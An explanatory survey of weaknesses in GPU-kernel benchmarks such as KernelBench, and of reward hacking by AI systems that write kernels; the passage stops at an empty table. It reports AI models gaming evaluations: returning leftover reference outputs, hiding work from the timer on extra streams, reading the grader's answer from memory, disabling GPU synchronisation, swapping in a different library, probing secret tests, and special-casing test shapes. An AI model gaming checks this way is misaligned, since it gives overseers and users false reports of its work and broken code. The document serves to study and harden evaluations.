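A speedup only counts if the new kernel gives the right answer, which KernelBench checks on five random inputs. A kernel with an unintentional bug can still pass, either because the error is smaller than the tolerance or because the test inputs don't trigger it.

### A tolerance larger than the answer

The harness compares the two outputs element by element and accepts the kernel if every element satisfies

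|kernel − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, which is the same for every element, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which allows larger errors on larger numbers. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. If the correct value is 100, the harness accepts anything from 98.99 to 101.01. If it is 0.001, the harness accepts anything from about −0.009 to 0.011, including zero, numbers with the wrong sign and a value ten times too large.

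One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the average output is 1 ÷ 393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The test's absolute tolerance is about 4,000 times larger than that, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every trial, as Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker*. The test misses larger relative errors as the rows get longer. An error of up to 39% can go unnoticed in a row of 64 numbers, and an error of 2,500 times the correct value can go unnoticed in a row of 393,216. Log-softmax, which returns the logarithms of the same fractions, is much easier to check because its outputs are around 10 in size.

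KernelBench's current code uses a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, but this is still too loose for at least two problems. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, the largest output in the softmax problem is 4.02 × 10⁻⁶, so a kernel that returns only zeros still passes. The same is true of a problem that divides a tensor by its overall magnitude, where the largest output is 3.98 × 10⁻⁵. Two generated kernels in that study passed without doing the required computation.

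A single tolerance for all 250 problems is bound to be too loose for some and too strict for others, so tightening it can reject correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a correct kernel can differ from PyTorch by up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ on long sums because it adds the numbers in a different order. When they tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, and some of the rejected kernels were probably correct.

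### Inputs that never reach the mistake

KernelBench draws most of its test inputs uniformly from the range between 0 and 1, where a missing ReLU makes no difference. A softmax kernel can also pass without subtracting the largest number in each row before taking exponentials. That subtraction prevents overflow, since the exponential of 89 is already too large for a 32-bit float, but inputs below 1 don't cause overflow even without it.

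More random trials do not help, because none of them can draw a negative number. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 838 generated kernels. Going from 5 random inputs to 32 raised the number of rejected kernels from 177 to 179. With a different set of 32 inputs, which included zeros, extreme values and unusual first or last elements, the test rejected 309.

On some problems, a kernel can pass the correctness test by returning a constant. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking the mean of a softmax. The mean is the same whatever the input values, because the fractions always add up to 1 and their number is fixed. Another of its examples subtracts 2 from the input and then applies ReLU, which gives zero for every input below 2.

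Fixed tensor shapes hide mistakes too. A GPU kernel divides its work among blocks of threads, for example with 256 elements per block. A list of 1,024 elements fills four blocks exactly, but a list of 1,000 leaves spare threads in the last block, and the kernel needs a guard to stop them from reading or writing past the end of the list. KernelBench's sizes usually fill the blocks exactly, so the test doesn't catch a missing guard.

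Averaging can hide a plainly different computation. One Level 1 problem calculates the hinge loss, a measure of classification error, from a table of 32,768 × 32,768 predictions and a list of 32,768 targets, each 1 or −1. The PyTorch program multiplies each column by a target, but a kernel by Kimi K2.6 multiplied each row by one instead. Zhang and colleagues report that it ran 8.3× faster than the baseline and passed even their rescaled and negative inputs. The result is an average over more than a billion random entries, so both versions give almost the same number. Real predictions depend on the targets, and there the two versions would differ. (There is one target per example, and each row is an example, so the kernel arguably computes what the problem's author intended. But the task was to reproduce the PyTorch program.)

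### The one-pass variance formula

GroupNorm, a common step in image networks, shifts and rescales a group of numbers so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. To do this, the kernel first has to calculate the mean and variance. The safe method reads the numbers twice, once for the mean and once for the average squared distance from it. A faster method reads them only once, adds up the numbers and their squares, and uses the formula

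variance = mean of the squares − square of the mean

The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make their results differ on a computer. Suppose the mean is 10,000 and the variance is 1, so the mean of the squares is 100,000,001. Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the mean of the squares to 100,000,000. It then subtracts the square of the mean, also 100,000,000, and gets a variance of 0.

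GPT-5.5 used this formula in a fused kernel for Problem 37 on Level 2. Zhang and colleagues measured an error below 10⁻⁴ on the usual inputs, 0.236 after multiplying the inputs by 3, and 0.089 after multiplying them by 0.01. The last two errors are large because GroupNorm's outputs are typically around 1 in size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the formula and note that leading models consistently choose it because it saves a pass over the data. A benchmark that rewards speed and tests only on small inputs encourages that choice.

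The kernel for Problem 37 passes the usual test but fails on inputs only three times as large, and the formula may not fully explain why. If every number in a group triples, both terms of the formula grow ninefold, so the subtraction loses no more digits than before. The kernel's other steps may account for the failure, or it may contain a second mistake. GPT-5.5's BF16 kernel for Problem 94 uses the same formula and counted as correct.

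### Measuring the test with planted faults

Examples like these show that wrong kernels can pass, but not how often. Software engineers have long evaluated tests with mutation analysis, in which they plant small faults in a correct program and count how many the test catches. Du and colleagues applied it to KernelBench in September 2026, starting from simple CUDA kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for 188 Level 1 and Level 2 problems.

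Du and colleagues used 124 fixed rules to plant 10,303 faults in these kernels. One rule turns a plus into a minus, for instance, and another removes a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Some of the altered kernels did not compile, and others behaved exactly like the original, so the researchers counted a fault only if they found an input on which the altered kernel failed and the original passed, which left 7,384 faults. KernelBench's standard check, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, caught 6,136 of them and missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

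| Type of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reading along the wrong axis | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Handling ties differently | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Missing guard at the end of the data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Missing barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Adding up in 16-bit numbers | 271 | 78.6% |

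The table covers all but 22 of the 7,384 faults. Random inputs exercise nearly every addition and multiplication in a kernel, so most arithmetic faults show up. But a missing barrier affects the output only if one thread overtakes another, which rarely happens on small, regular workloads.

Of the 271 precision faults, 183 involve storing the result as a 16-bit number, and the check missed 169 of these. KernelBench's tolerance is generous partly to allow lower precision, so many of these kernels are acceptable by its standard. Without the precision faults, the check misses about 14.6% of the remaining faults. But nearly half of the planted faults are arithmetic, the easiest type to catch. With equal numbers of all six types, the miss rate would be 28%.

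The miss rate also varies between problems. On half of them the check misses less than about 10% of the faults, but on some transposed convolutions and long sums it misses 40% to 73%. On 48 of the 50 complete networks in Level 3, it misses at least 17.3%. Du and colleagues left out the other two because the official PyTorch programs for them fail the benchmark's own tolerance when compared with the same programs run in 64-bit numbers, so the check can't meaningfully judge any 32-bit kernel there.

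In *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 90 kernels generated by an AI system. They confirmed that 616 of their planted faults changed a kernel's behaviour, and a five-input check missed 77 of these, or 12.5%. Another 450 faults remain unresolved, so the true rate could be higher. The results of the two experiments agree reasonably well, given that they used different kernels and rules.

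These percentages are shares of faults, not of accepted kernels. Suppose a model writes 100 kernels and 20 are faulty. A check that misses 16.9% of faults accepts about 3 of the 20 along with the 80 correct kernels, so about 4% of the accepted kernels are wrong. If 60 of the 100 are faulty, the check accepts about 10 of them along with the 40 correct kernels, so about 20% of the accepted kernels are wrong. Passing the check is therefore a much less reliable sign of a correct kernel when the model is weak.

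### Better inputs and inputs that are too harsh

Testing with larger and more varied numbers, the obvious remedy, can make correct kernels fail. The rounding differences between two correct kernels grow with the size of the inputs, but the tolerance grows with the size of the sum, which stays small when positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. Du and colleagues found that on sums of 4,096 numbers with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 was enough to make a correct kernel fail. Much larger inputs did not cause failures if they all had the same sign, because the tolerance then grew too.

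This limit matters for random testers that draw numbers of very different sizes. Du and colleagues reconstructed one that Sarkar (2026) describes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Their version, which drew numbers with magnitudes spanning six powers of ten, caught 86.2% of the planted faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

The false rejections may not apply to Sarkar's original tester. Sarkar describes varying the tensor shapes and number formats but does not mention such a wide range of magnitudes. The original tester also compares kernels with a 64-bit reference, uses a separate tolerance for each operation, and rejected none of the 16 correct kernels in Sarkar's study. Du and colleagues had already made this kind of mistake in an early version of their audit, when they guessed how KernelBench-Verified rescales its inputs and saw false rejections that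 its real inputs do not cause. The limit itself is well supported, but the count of 107 is therefore weak evidence against the original tester.

Choosing inputs carefully works better than adding more. For each problem, Du and colleagues selected the two inputs that together caught the most faults, out of all those they had tried. These pairs, usually an ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness, caught 98.0% of the faults, while the official five inputs caught 83.1%. To check for overfitting, they selected pairs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, where the pairs still caught 94.8%. But both halves come from the same problems and the same 124 rules, so a new kind of bug could escape more often.

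A language model wrote many of the targeted inputs, and it caught more faults when told what to look for. Du and colleagues tested this on 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed. Random testing caught 21.6% of them, and the model caught 42.9% when told only that tests can miss subtle bugs. It caught 61.0% when given a list of fault types and the safe range of input sizes, although it also had more attempts. When shown examples of the actual faults, it caught 57.3%.

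Du and colleagues also found that KernelBench-Verified catches 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check, 4.0 from its rescaled and negative inputs and 4.5 from its stricter tolerance. It still misses many boundary and indexing faults because it keeps the tensor shapes fixed.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Sarkar planted ten typical mistakes in kernels by hand, such as forgetting a square root or a scaling factor. He reports that the usual fixed-shape check misses all ten, while a tester that varies the shapes catches them all on five types of GPU. *KernelMutate* contradicts his result for the fixed-shape check. Li and colleagues adapted a plain five-input check with a tolerance of 0.01 to the same kernels, and it caught all ten bugs without rejecting any of the 16 correct kernels.

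Arithmetic supports Li and colleagues on most of these bugs. One leaves out the factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every output. For an input of 0.5, the buggy kernel returns 0.69 instead of about 0.35, an error far larger than the tolerance of about 0.013. However, a softmax bug supports Sarkar's case for varying the shapes, because it appears on rows of 3 numbers but not on rows of 256. Sarkar also notes that hand-planted bugs don't show how often real models make such mistakes.

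*KernelMutate* tested 838 real kernels from three public collections, mostly produced by systems from 2025. Of the 548 that passed a five-input check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers, 136 (24.8%) failed further tests with 32-bit numbers. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit formats, nearly always because they did not run, and support for those formats had never been promised. The two groups together make up 91% of the 548, which Li and colleagues rightly do not call a defect rate.

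Even the 24.8% is probably too high for ordinary use. Some failures occur only on extreme numbers, and the same tests flagged 7 of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels. A second version of the tests, with inputs chosen based on each kernel's code, flagged only 2 of those 16 but still found 32-bit failures in 120 of the accepted kernels.

One of those kernels applies ReLU correctly but also overwrites its input, which could cause errors in a later step that needs the original values. The overwriting changes nothing when the inputs are positive. Another program contained a custom kernel for part of an image network but never called it, so ordinary PyTorch code produced every result that passed. When Li and colleagues connected the kernel, its output had the wrong shape.

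The same group reached a lower figure that month in a second study, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compared six harnesses with a more thorough audit of 716 kernels. On the two main collections, the audit failed 56% to 71% of the kernels that a harness had accepted and the audit could judge. But most of them failed for calling library routines that the audit's own rules forbid. Only 4.0% to 10.1% gave wrong outputs. One kernel from another collection was right on its first run and wrong on the second and third, so a test that runs it only once would miss the error.

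*KernelAudit* also suggests that tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 10⁻⁴ removes roughly half of the wrong kernels, and that tightening it further achieves little more. In the four harnesses with a tolerance of 0.01, between 8.4% and 10.1% of accepted kernels gave wrong outputs, compared with about 4% in the two with tolerances of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. All six harnesses also rejected some good kernels, between 5.2% and 12.2% of those that passed the audit.

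Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed checks that involve no tolerance, such as whether the kernel gives the same output on every run. Most of the failing kernels mishandled infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0 ÷ 0) by returning an ordinary number. Without the check for infinities and NaN, the failure rate is 8.7%. Mishandling these values makes no difference on ordinary inputs, but it matters to engineers who rely on NaN as a sign that training has gone wrong.

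| Study | Accepted kernels | Found wrong | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelAudit* | 214 to 329 per harness | 4.0% to 10.1% | Wrong output on valid inputs |
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 | 8.7% | Failure on a check without tolerance, ignoring NaN and infinity |
| *KernelMutate* | 548 | 24.8% | Any failure with 32-bit numbers, including extreme ones |
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 | 39.5% | Failure on a check without tolerance, including NaN and infinity |

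An earlier estimate is also high. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that KernelBench overestimates correctness by 31%, based on additional tests that a language model had generated. That estimate covers only Level 1 and older models. The 4% to 10% range is probably the best guide to how many accepted kernels of that generation are wrong on ordinary inputs. Stronger models may do better. GPT-5.5 solved 98.4% of the problems in KernelBench-Verified, although it had five attempts at each.

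The weakness of random testing also affects established software. *Racer* (2026), which presents a tool for finding kernel bugs, reports 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries, where random testing is standard. One bug is in an operation that sets small numbers to zero. The kernel's output differs from PyTorch's only when an input exactly equals the threshold, 0.5 by default, and a random test will hardly ever draw that number.

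A mathematical proof could cover every input, but current tools are limited. *LARK* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean to check kernels, describes two earlier systems that others have applied to AI-written code. ProofWright can prove that a kernel matches its reference only for simple element-by-element operations. Volta handles more, but it treats numbers as exact, with no rounding, and the one-pass variance formula is correct under that assumption.

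## Programs that exploit the evaluation software

A kernel with an accidental bug can pass a weak test by luck. Other programs score well because the harness records something other than the work the task requires. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward.

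An evaluator can often identify the fault behind a suspicious speedup by changing one thing at a time. If the score drops sharply when the harness changes and the task stays the same, the program was exploiting the harness. A kernel with an ordinary bug computes the wrong result in any harness, and better test inputs expose it. An overfitted kernel computes the right result and really is fast, but only for the sizes or data that the benchmark measures. This test depends only on the program's behavior, so it works whether or not the model planned the exploit.

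| What the program exploits | How it gains |
|---|---|
| Leftover results | It returns an answer that the harness computed earlier |
| The clock | Part of the work runs where the timer does not count it |
| The original code | It calls the reference program, which is correct by definition |
| The evaluation's own files | It replaces the timing function, the tests or the library under test |
| Hidden answers | The agent finds the expected output or the secret tests and works backwards |
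| A faulty task | The right output is constant, or the original does needless work |

The last row is a borderline case because a program that exploits a faulty task may give the right output every time without altering the harness.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels by evolutionary search. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as eager PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems. The median speedup was 1.52× on those 186 and 1.34× on all 250. The paper also reported speedups of 50× or more for a few operations. Sakana published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

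The kernels were public, so outsiders could run them. Within about a day, users of the social network X found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150× was about three times slower than PyTorch. One user ran the two programs in both orders and found that the kernel passed only when the PyTorch program ran first, because the kernel's output memory still held PyTorch's answer.

Sakana admitted the fault within days and apologised. It said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company promised to fix the harness and revise its results. The search had picked the fastest kernels from a pool that included invalid ones, so nobody could know how many of the 186 successes were real without rerunning the kernels.

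Later in 2025, the company followed up with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a new version of the system on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 problems, using models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they excluded the problems they considered contaminated. Because these are new runs, they do not show what the February kernels would have scored in a sound harness.

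They describe two kernels as cheating. One had a speedup of 51× on multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The other had a speedup of 124× on a chain of operations that includes the softmax of a single number. That softmax is always 1, and the later steps only turn it into another fixed number, so the correct output is the same for every input and the kernel just writes it. If both kernels count towards the average of 3.13×, together they contribute about 0.9 of it.

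Neither kernel interferes with the harness, and both appear to compute what the PyTorch program computes. The first is faster because the PyTorch program is wasteful, and the second is useless because nobody needs the computation.

The correction to 1.49× may also be too large. The filter removed 88 of the 200 problems, about 60 of them only because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had judged the PyTorch program inefficient or partly redundant. One of these is the GELU problem, where fusion brings a real gain over eager mode. A fair figure for the same runs is probably between 1.49× and 3.13×.

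Sakana's hardened benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of starting weights. Its tasks come from a small image classifier, a ResNet and a Llama language model, and many include the backward pass used in training. On twelve tasks, Lange and colleagues found speedups of up to 2.5× over eager PyTorch in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass. Each kernel cost about $5 in model fees. The search therefore found real improvements, but they were far smaller than the speedups of 50× and more in the original announcement.

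The new system also asks language models to screen each kernel before it runs on a GPU. Each screener was tested on a balanced set of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 82% for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for incorrect numerical results, which is high enough to save GPU time but too low to certify that a kernel is correct. With the screeners, the share of forward-pass kernels that were valid rose from 55–70% to 80–85%.

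### Reused memory and uncounted work

Researchers at Stanford and the coding company Cognition encountered the same memory fault when they used KernelBench to train a model. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kevin* that the harness ran the reference program immediately before the kernel under test. PyTorch reuses released memory for the next request of a similar size, so the kernel's output tensor could occupy the same memory that had held the reference output. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would then pass, since the old values filled the rest. If it computed a quarter of the output in a quarter of the time, the harness would report a 4× speedup. The researchers fixed this by running the kernel before the reference program.

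Some programs written by CUDA-L1, a model that the company DeepReinforce trained by reinforcement learning in 2025, exploited a flaw in KernelBench's timer. A GPU accepts work through queues called streams, and work in different streams can run at the same time. The timer placed its start and stop marks in the main stream, so when a program created extra streams and sent the computation there, the timer could stop before the computation finished. If a job takes 10 milliseconds and handing it to another stream takes 0.5, the timer records 0.5 milliseconds and the harness reports a speedup of 20×. The output is still correct when the harness checks it, because the check happens after all the work has finished.

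DeepReinforce found that 82 of the 250 programs used this loophole, which had raised the average speedup to 18×. Making the timer wait for every stream before it stops closes the loophole. With corrected timing, the company reported an average speedup of 3.12×.

Extra streams can legitimately save time by running independent operations side by side, so a harness that banned them would reject some good programs. If the harness instead waits for every stream to finish before it stops the timer, it will measure only the real gain.

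### Why search and training find the faults

An evolutionary search generates many candidates, keeps the fastest ones that pass, and uses them as examples for the next generation. If one candidate in a thousand accidentally triggered a fault in the harness, a search of 17,000 candidates would produce about 17 such cases. The search would keep them because a false 100× speedup ranks above a real 1.5× one. Sakana's original system showed the language model up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, so that it could infer what makes a kernel fast. A kernel with a false speedup would come last in that list, as the best example to follow. An ordinary bug that leaves the output unwritten is enough to start this process, so the model does not have to understand the harness.

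Reinforcement learning strengthens exploits in a similar way. In Baronio and colleagues' single-turn training, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. The training method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A higher advantage makes the model more likely to produce similar answers in future. Suppose 15 attempts fail and one copies the PyTorch program. The copy is correct and has a speedup of 1×, so it scores 1.3, and its advantage is about 3.9. A genuine kernel with a speedup of 5× would get the same advantage if it were the only success, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. If eight genuine kernels in the group also scored 1.3, the copy's advantage would be only about 0.9. Exploits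 therefore get the strongest reinforcement on problems the model cannot yet solve legitimately.

Baronio and colleagues saw this with a small model of 7 billion parameters. It copied the reference program, inherited its code, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger starting model that was more likely to earn rewards without cheating, but it still took shortcuts. On the Level 2 problems, it wrote a kernel for an easy step such as ReLU and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch.

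To stop the model from exploiting the evaluation software, Kevin's developers gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's own neural-network operators or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". These rules are easy to enforce, but they block only known tricks, and they also forbid sensible programs that use a tuned library for the multiplication and a new kernel for the rest. After training, Kevin averaged a speedup of 1.10× over eager PyTorch on 100 unseen problems, counting the best of 16 attempts with eight rounds of revision each and scoring failures as zero. The starting model averaged 0.53×. Because the rules ban library calls, these figures may understate what the model could do for a user who allowed them.

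*Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trained a model to write kernels in the GPU language Triton, relies less on forbidden words. Its harness checks whether the program runs the submitted kernel, which catches programs that define a kernel and never call it. It also measures the share of the program's GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and bases part of the reward on that share. If a ReLU accounts for 2% of the running time, a model that replaces only the ReLU earns very little of this extra reward. This discourages the lazy solutions that Baronio and colleagues saw, while still allowing programs to mix new and existing code.

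### How common the behaviour is

The best-known rates of reward hacking come from GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to speed up real software libraries such as NumPy. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a HackDetector, described in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, asks several times whether the agent's patch is a reward hack, and takes the majority answer. Shetty and Jain tuned the criteria by manually checking hundreds of flagged patches.

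On average, the detector flagged 30% of the solutions from leading models of the time as hacks. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, that share was as high as 30%. Most of the hacks that passed were too slow to count, so at the 95% speed threshold, only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that would have raised a model's score.

Even that moved o3 from second to sixth place in the ranking. The GSO leaderboard now shows a hack-adjusted score next to the ordinary one.

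These rates depend heavily on what the detector counts as a hack. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* describes four flagged patches, and only one of them interferes with the evaluation. In that patch, o3 added a start-up file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy from the one the agent was supposed to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked whether a list of row numbers was consecutive by looking only at the first, middle and last entries, so for the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 it would return rows 0 to 4. This could equally be an honest mistake. A Gemini model made another library faster by removing the code that lets users save certain objects to disk, a feature the tests did not cover.

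GPT-5's patch is the hardest to classify. For 16-bit numbers, it replaced NumPy's exponential function with a table of precomputed answers for all 65,536 possible inputs. Shetty and Jain call it a hack because it speeds up only the case that some tests measure and replaces the public function with a wrapper that lacks some of its normal behaviour. The patch is closer to overfitting than to interference. They acknowledge that the boundary is "surprisingly ambiguous" and give no error rate for the detector.

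METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported comparable rates in June 2025. It detected reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs by o3 (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differ because agents on RE-Bench can see the whole scoring function. In one RE-Bench task, where the goal is a faster kernel, o3 searched the memory of the running harness for the answer the grader had already computed. It also disabled the instruction that makes the timer wait for the GPU.

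Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for several wordings of a task. The reward-hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs per wording, so the differences may be due to chance.

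Warning agents that cheating will lead to disqualification may reduce cheating. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, asked o3 to speed up a training script while keeping the resulting model almost unchanged. In all 10 runs, o3 avoided the training, typically by copying the finished model that the scorer used for comparison. Stating explicitly that copying was not allowed had no effect, but the disqualification warning reduced the number of runs with hacks to 3 of 10. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the experiment covers one task and one model, and a language model decided which runs counted as hacks.

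METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

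The result depended largely on how METR treated these runs. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

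Other 2026 results are also high, though they come from different tests. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. He also cites Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. An auditor model classified 63% of the successful repairs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution. Many evaluators would call that contamination, since an agent can look up an answer without touching the evaluation software.

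It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and another benchmark showed the same, except among Claude models. A third study found less reward hacking in more capable models. These results do not establish a trend because the studies count different things and use tasks of different difficulty. They also concern software in general, so their percentages may not apply to kernel benchmarks.

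### An agent told only to maximise a number

One objection to all these figures is that the agent has done nothing wrong. If the instructions are to minimize the reported time, a program that avoids being timed properly follows them exactly. On this view, "cheating" just means finding a solution that the evaluator failed to foresee, and whoever wrote the harness is at fault.

This objection is often fair as a point about blame. The small model in Baronio and colleagues' early experiments copied the reference program, and the scoring rule rewarded it. The objection is weaker where the task stated a rule. METR's definition covers strategies that the task disallows, and in the small replication o3 copied the finished model even after the prompt had forbidden it.

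But a benchmark score can be bad evidence of ability even if nobody is to blame. In guidance from late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. A kernel that returns leftover results would produce garbage in a real network, whatever the instructions were. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the task.

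This standard is hard to apply because evaluators do not always make their intent clear, and they can revise it after seeing a result they dislike. A kernel that works only for KernelBench's fixed shapes fits the intent of the benchmark's makers, even if a library developer would reject it. The diagonal-matrix kernel is harder to classify because it produces the same output faster, as KernelBench requires, yet Sakana lists it as an exploit. It seems better to attribute its speedup to a weak baseline and to reserve "reward hacking" for programs whose measured gain depends on the harness or on leaving out work that the user needs.

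An exploit is also evidence of some ability. An agent that can find the grader's answer in memory may well be able to write a decent kernel too, so scoring the run as zero can understate what the agent could have done honestly. Rerunning the task with the loophole closed would give a better estimate than either a zero or the original score, which overstates what the agent did.

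## Solutions fitted to the inputs and settings that are measured

A harness that works as intended can also give a misleading score to a program that is fast or correct only on the benchmark's inputs and settings.

### A ReLU kernel that recognises the test

KernelBench's Problem 19 applies ReLU to a 4,096 × 393,216 table of random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's program checks the table's dimensions and returns the input unchanged if they match those in the problem. Otherwise it runs an ordinary, correct ReLU kernel that GPT-5.5 also wrote. The standard test recorded a speedup of 374×, the highest in the experiment.

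No genuine ReLU kernel could come close to that. The table holds 1.6 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, so reading it once and writing the result once moves 12.9 GB. The H200 can move 4.8 TB a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's ReLU already makes only one pass over the data, so another kernel could save little time.

Changing the input shape cannot reveal the shortcut, because the kernel falls back to correct code for other shapes. On a 1,000 × 1,000 table, the shape comparison fails, the ordinary kernel runs and the output is right, even if the table contains negative numbers. Only negative numbers in a table of exactly 4,096 × 393,216 expose the shortcut. The negated inputs in KernelBench-Verified expose it because they keep the original shapes.

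Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate and argue that the model included the fallback to pass tests with other shapes. KernelBench's prompt gave the model the code that generates the inputs, including the size of the table and the range of the numbers. But a programmer who wrongly believed that tables of this size never contain negative numbers might write the same code as the model did, so that code alone does not show whether the shortcut was deliberate. Either way, a user's network with a layer of this size would lose its ReLU without any error message.

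The test inputs mainly affect the speed of GPT-5.5's kernel for Problem 90, not its correctness. The task is a cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all the numbers so far in a row of 32,768. Random numbers between 0 and 1 shrink the product so fast that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero within about 150 steps. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row once the product reaches zero, which makes it 4.3× faster than PyTorch. If the product never reaches zero, the kernel never stops early, and once it is zero, multiplying by any finite number leaves it at zero. The outputs could be wrong in special cases, such as an infinity later in the row, but Zhang and colleagues seem too harsh in classing the kernel as a hack and suggesting that larger inputs would break it. On numbers close to 1, each thread would have to work through its whole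 row, and the gain would probably vanish.

This kernel turned up in an audit of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under the stricter protocol. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged each kernel's code. Both flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues accepted four of those as hacks. Claude alone flagged another eight, which use incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions but produce outputs within the tolerance. Adding these eight to the four hacks gives 12 questionable kernels, or 2.6% of those audited.

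The researchers then removed the input code and the exact sizes from the prompts for the four accepted cases, and the models wrote kernels without the shortcuts. This suggests that seeing the test inputs encourages models to fit their kernels to those inputs, although new attempts with the full prompt might also have dropped some of the shortcuts.

### How often gains fail on a held-out setting

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measures how often an ordinary search produces fitted kernels. Its 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, use Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working kernel and had 10 to 15 rounds to improve it on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far, with timings for each measured setting, and proposed a new one. The harness kept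 the new kernel only if it scored higher on the measured settings, of which there were typically three. This is about the simplest possible evolutionary search, with one parent and one offspring per round.

After the last round, the harness scored the final kernel on a held-out setting, such as a new problem size, a different cryptographic parameter or data with a different distribution. The instructions required kernels that work for any parameter values, and nobody asked the models to game the benchmark.

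Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of those 53 (30%) gave wrong outputs or failed to beat the starting kernel by 5%. Gallego distinguishes four ways a kernel can be fitted to the measured settings.

| Failure mode | Example | Speedup on measured settings | Speedup on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
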